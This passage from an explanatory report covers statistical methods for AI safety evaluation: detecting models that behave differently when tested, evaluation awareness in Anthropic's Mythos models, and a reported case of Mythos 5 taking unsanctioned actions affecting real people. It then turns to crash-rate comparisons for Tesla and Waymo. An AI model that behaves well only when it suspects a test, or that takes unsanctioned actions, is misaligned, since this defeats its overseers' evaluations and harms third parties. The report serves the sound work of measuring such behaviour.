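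The two studies seem to disagree about harmless prompts. One links performance on them to reasoning. The study of eight safety benchmarks instead found that models that refuse more strictly do worse on them, but it included no reasoning tests, so it had little chance of finding a reasoning factor. Ai2 acknowledges that the abilities its method finds depend on the benchmarks it includes. All the models in its study were released by March 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising harmless prompts.

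### Detecting a changed model

Item response theory can also help detect a model that behaves differently during a test. Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of passing an easy question and a 20% chance of passing a hard one. It will pass only the easy one 72% of the time and only the hard one 2% of the time. Both results give a score of one out of two, but passing only the hard question is suspicious. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable the whole pattern of answers is.

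*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this on models told that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some were extra cautious on every question, and others only in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the statistic caught 90% of test runs in which the model was extra cautious in one category and 97% of those in which it was extra cautious after a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious on every question, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a normal model with higher ability.

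To detect uniform caution, the researchers compared the model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate. Uniform caution typically raised ability by 1.69 units, enough to increase the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 84% on a question with a discrimination of 1. This check caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97% of runs of each type.

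Even with detection rates this high, most flagged models can be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 models were cautious in only one category, the person-fit statistic would flag 45 of them, but also 95 of the 950 normal models. Only about a third of the 140 flagged models would be cautious in just one category.

The researchers also compared individual answers to check whether a company had replaced the model behind an online service. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 had abilities too similar for a 40-question test to separate, but the two models in each of these pairs typically gave different results on about 1,050 questions. Using new answers from 16 online services, the researchers correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models.

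All the cautious models had been instructed to be cautious, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. Comparing a model's estimate with an earlier one also works only if the model behaved normally in the earlier test. If it has been unusually careful in every test since its release, both estimates will be too high by about the same amount.

### When the model suspects a test

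Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for unspoken suspicion by examining the models' internal states during automated audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, a grader judged that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

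Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios. Then

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

If a model never failed when it suspected a test, its failure rate the rest of the time would be the measured rate divided by 1 − s, where s is the share of scenarios in which it suspected one. For the sandbox test's measured rate of 3.1%, that gives 5.4% if s is 43% and 62% if s is 95%. The 43% comes from other tests, so 5.4% is only an illustration, but a low failure rate is much weaker evidence about real use when nearly every scenario looks like a test.

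The same equation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 failed 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test, it would have to suspect one in at least 92% of scenarios to bring its overall rate down to 3.1%. That is possible, but it is far more suspicion than the audits found. A small difference in suspicion could, however, easily create or reverse the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

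Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In the four break-ins, Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, and a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. A test could then overstate the failure rate in real use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%). The tasks differed from those in the sandbox test, so this result isn't evidence for or against that test's 39%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or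 because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An experiment could help show whether a model fails less often when it suspects a test. Evaluators would run the same scenarios in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and compare the failure rates. If the rate rose from 3.1% in the first version to 6.2% in the second, about 720 scenarios per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The evaluators would also have to check that the model was less suspicious in the second version, because otherwise equal failure rates could simply mean that it was equally suspicious in both.

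## Automated cars: crash rates and the roads they drive

Evaluators can give two language models the same test scenarios, but they can't send an automated car and a human driver through the same traffic. Companies divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with a human crash rate. A crash rate depends on the driver, but also on the roads, the age of the car, which crashes people report, and luck. Tesla and Waymo both claim far lower crash rates than human drivers, but they correct for these factors to very different degrees.

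### The same driver on different roads

Suppose every driver, human or automated, has 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 3 on city streets. People who split their miles evenly between the two have 2 crashes per million miles. An automated car that drives 90% of its miles on freeways has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2 crashes per million miles. Its crash rate is 40% lower than theirs, even though it is no more skilled at driving.

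The mix of roads is the car's exposure, much like a trading agent's exposure to the market. To remove its effect, an evaluator applies the human rates to the car's own miles and adds up the results:

expected crashes = sum over road types of (car's miles × human crash rate)

Human drivers covering a million miles on the car's mix of roads would have 1.2 crashes, the same number as the car had. The same calculation works for weather, time of day or the driver's age, if there are records of both human crashes and human miles for each condition. Police reports cover many of the crashes, but mileage records are much harder to find.

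### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla began publishing safety reports in 2018. According to InsideEVs, the first report listed one crash every 3.35 million miles with Autopilot, every 1.92 million miles without it, and every 481,000 miles in the United States as a whole. Autopilot steers and controls the speed while the driver keeps watch. Noah Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, notes that until November 2022 drivers used this kind of automation almost exclusively on freeways.

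From mid-2018 to early 2021, Teslas averaged 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. Without Autopilot but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, they averaged 48.7, so the Autopilot rate was 43% lower. Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and for driver age, since a system will look safer if its users belong to age groups that crash less. The road adjustment used naturalistic driving studies, which record people's everyday driving.

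Road type alone could explain the 43% difference, judging by Tesla's more recent data. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.51 major collisions (those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint) per million miles overall, but only 0.21 on highways. If the same pattern held earlier, a system used only on highways would have shown a 58% reduction without being any safer than a human. This estimate is rough because cars and driving habits changed in between, but it is larger than 43%, so the difference is not evidence that Autopilot prevented crashes.

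Tesla also changed the comparison group. In January 2023, it merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, and revised its past figures. For the same 11 quarters, Autopilot's advantage grew from 43% to 62%, almost entirely because the revised manual crash rate was higher. In eight of those quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced.

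Goodall found this surprising, because the merged rate should have been close to the old rate for cars with safety features on. Teslas turn on automatic braking every time they start, and a survey of cars at service centres found that 93% had their crash prevention systems switched on. Missing data or a different way of classifying crashes could explain the discrepancy, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

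### The missing Autosteer miles

In January 2017, the US road safety regulator NHTSA announced that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. Electrek reported rates of 1.3 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.8 after. The second rate covered all driving after that point, whether or not Autosteer was on.

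NHTSA did not publish the data. Quality Control Systems, a statistical consulting firm, sued for them and reported the results in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had divided 86 crashes by 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed, and 192 crashes by 235.9 million miles afterward. But for more than half of the 43,781 cars, Tesla had not supplied the mileage at installation. It had supplied readings from some time before and some time after, or only the later one. NHTSA left out the miles in between.

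For 14,260 cars, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. For another 8,881 cars, the gaps between the two mileage readings totaled about 59 million miles. If about 46 million of those miles had been driven before installation, the overall crash rates before and after would have been equal.

Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage records, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes, and the data can't show whether it made the cars safer. The two rates come from 32 and 64 crashes, so the true increase could be between about 4% and 143%, even if the cars were typical of the whole fleet. Quality Control Systems also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed, so it doubted even this part of the data. In Claims Journal (2019), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called NHTSA's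 figure a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended.

### Tesla's current comparison

Tesla's newer system, FSD (Supervised), also drives on city streets, but the driver still has to watch the road. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports one major collision per 5.1 million miles with FSD and one per 699,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla describes this as seven times fewer collisions.

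Tesla estimates the US average by dividing total miles driven nationwide by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing. It considers these crashes the closest match in severity to its own major collisions. But cars often need towing when no airbag has gone off, so the US figure includes milder crashes. Reuters asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026).

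In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineer Philip Koopman objects to comparing FSD with the average US car, which is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. On highways, FSD went about six times as many miles per major collision as the average US car, but only 1.8 times as many as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. Koopman also criticises Tesla for counting a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, when federal crash reports use 30 seconds. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

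Tesla replies that its own manually driven cars are the most direct comparison, because they use the same sensors and reporting system, and that the US average only reinforces the result. It says the five-second rule accounts for drivers who take over just before a crash. Comparing Teslas with Teslas solves the problem of mismatched crash definitions and much of the problem of old cars. It doesn't correct for the mix of roads, but Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard prepared for European regulators, makes that correction possible. The table shows major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The manual figures are for cars with active safety features.

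| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

FSD had 382 major collisions. At the manual rates for each type of road, the same mix of miles would have produced about 752, so the reduction on the same roads is 49%. Comparing the totals gives 61% because it doesn't adjust for the mix of roads.

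Luck can't explain a gap that large, but driving conditions might explain part of it. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Koopman notes reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, so people drive some of the hardest miles. Suppose difficult conditions make a crash five times as likely, and they account for 30% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles. FSD would then show 45% fewer crashes even if it were no safer than manual driving in the same conditions. Only an imbalance about that extreme would explain most of the 49%, and nobody outside Tesla can check whether one exists.

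Even a fully corrected figure would measure the software and an attentive driver together, just as a coding agent's score measures a model and its scaffold together. Tesla itself argues that FSD's safety depends partly on driver monitoring and on the driver's ability to take over.

Crude comparisons can also be unfair to Tesla. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles of ordinary driving. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h, while robotaxi operators have to report any contact that causes damage. The 14 crashes may include bumps too slight to meet Tesla's definition.

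### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

The benchmark starts by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because Waymo's own rate is per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. For all police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, counting vehicles raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

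Waymo then keeps only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. In the invented example, leaving out freeways would raise the human rate from 2 to 3. The city matters even more, because the benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

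Crash rates also differ within a city, so Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, for an average of 3. If a robotaxi drives three quarters of its miles downtown, the reweighted benchmark is 5. A robotaxi with a rate of 1 would be 80% below that benchmark, compared with 67% below the unweighted human average.

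The last step corrects for crashes that people don't report. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. But Waymo doesn't apply this correction to crashes that set off an airbag, and it had 82% fewer of those too.

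Even if reweighting had doubled the benchmark, removing both the reweighting and the correction for unreported crashes would still leave a 48% reduction. The benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers. Luck matters much less than error in the benchmark, since with about 180 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 80% to 85% if the benchmark is exact. More miles would narrow that interval but would not correct any error in the benchmark.

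### Checks from outside Waymo

Waymo has a strong commercial interest in the result, because it sells rides and needs permission to operate. Its researchers also helped develop the benchmark. But the law requires the company to report its crashes, the method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, analyzed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that it found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. This figure is compatible with Waymo's 82% because it includes crashes without injuries. An earlier Waymo study also found a smaller reduction in police-reported crashes (55%) than in injury crashes (80%).

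In Austin, however, the institute found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both could be right. But the institute's result is a reason not to assume the overall reduction applies in every city.

Newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

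As another check, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. If automated cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In Waymo's own figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 41% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but 9% of Waymo's. This supports the finding that Waymo does best at intersections, but shares can't show whether the total crash rate is lower.

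David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, while a passenger's alternative is usually a ride-hail driver. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on today's roads, and that no public data cover both crashes and miles driven by taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

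The 82% reduction is relative to the average driver, so it doesn't answer Zipper's question. If ride-hail drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64%. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis directly with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, but Cruise, another robotaxi company, had a much higher one. Waymo had driven only about a million miles, too few to show much about rare, serious crashes.

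Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates because the company publishes its mileage. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency to require them to report both mileage and road type.

### Off the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

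The 82% figure compares Waymo with human drivers on surface streets and uses data only through June, so the ban doesn't change it. The figure also doesn't resolve the regulator's concern, because it excludes freeways and because driving into a construction zone affects a crash rate only if the car hits something.

The ban does change the mix of miles from now on. At the invented example's rates, a fleet that went from 20% freeway miles to none would go from 2.6 crashes per million miles to 3.0, and so look 15% worse with no change in its driving. Comparing the fleet with a benchmark for surface streets alone avoids this error. Part of the increase would still be a real risk to passengers, because a trip that moves from the freeway to city streets has a higher risk of a crash per mile, even if the car drives equally well on both.

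### How many miles for a claim about deaths

About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the same 3/n rule as for safety tests without a failure, a fleet of automated cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the human one. With one death it would need about 430 million miles, and with two about 570 million. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it was safer.

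Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the first threshold, which assumes no deaths. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one death over that distance about 20% of the time. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately. The national death rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and rural roads. If the right death rate for Waymo's streets were half as high, the threshold would double to about 550 million miles.

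Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rates. Waymo had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, again if the benchmark is exact. This makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't measure it, because a system could prevent most serious injuries and still make rare fatal mistakes. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how realistically the simulation represents the cars and people.

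Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software. At 5 million miles a week, a single version would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles. A bad update could raise the death rate long before the increase showed up in the crash statistics.
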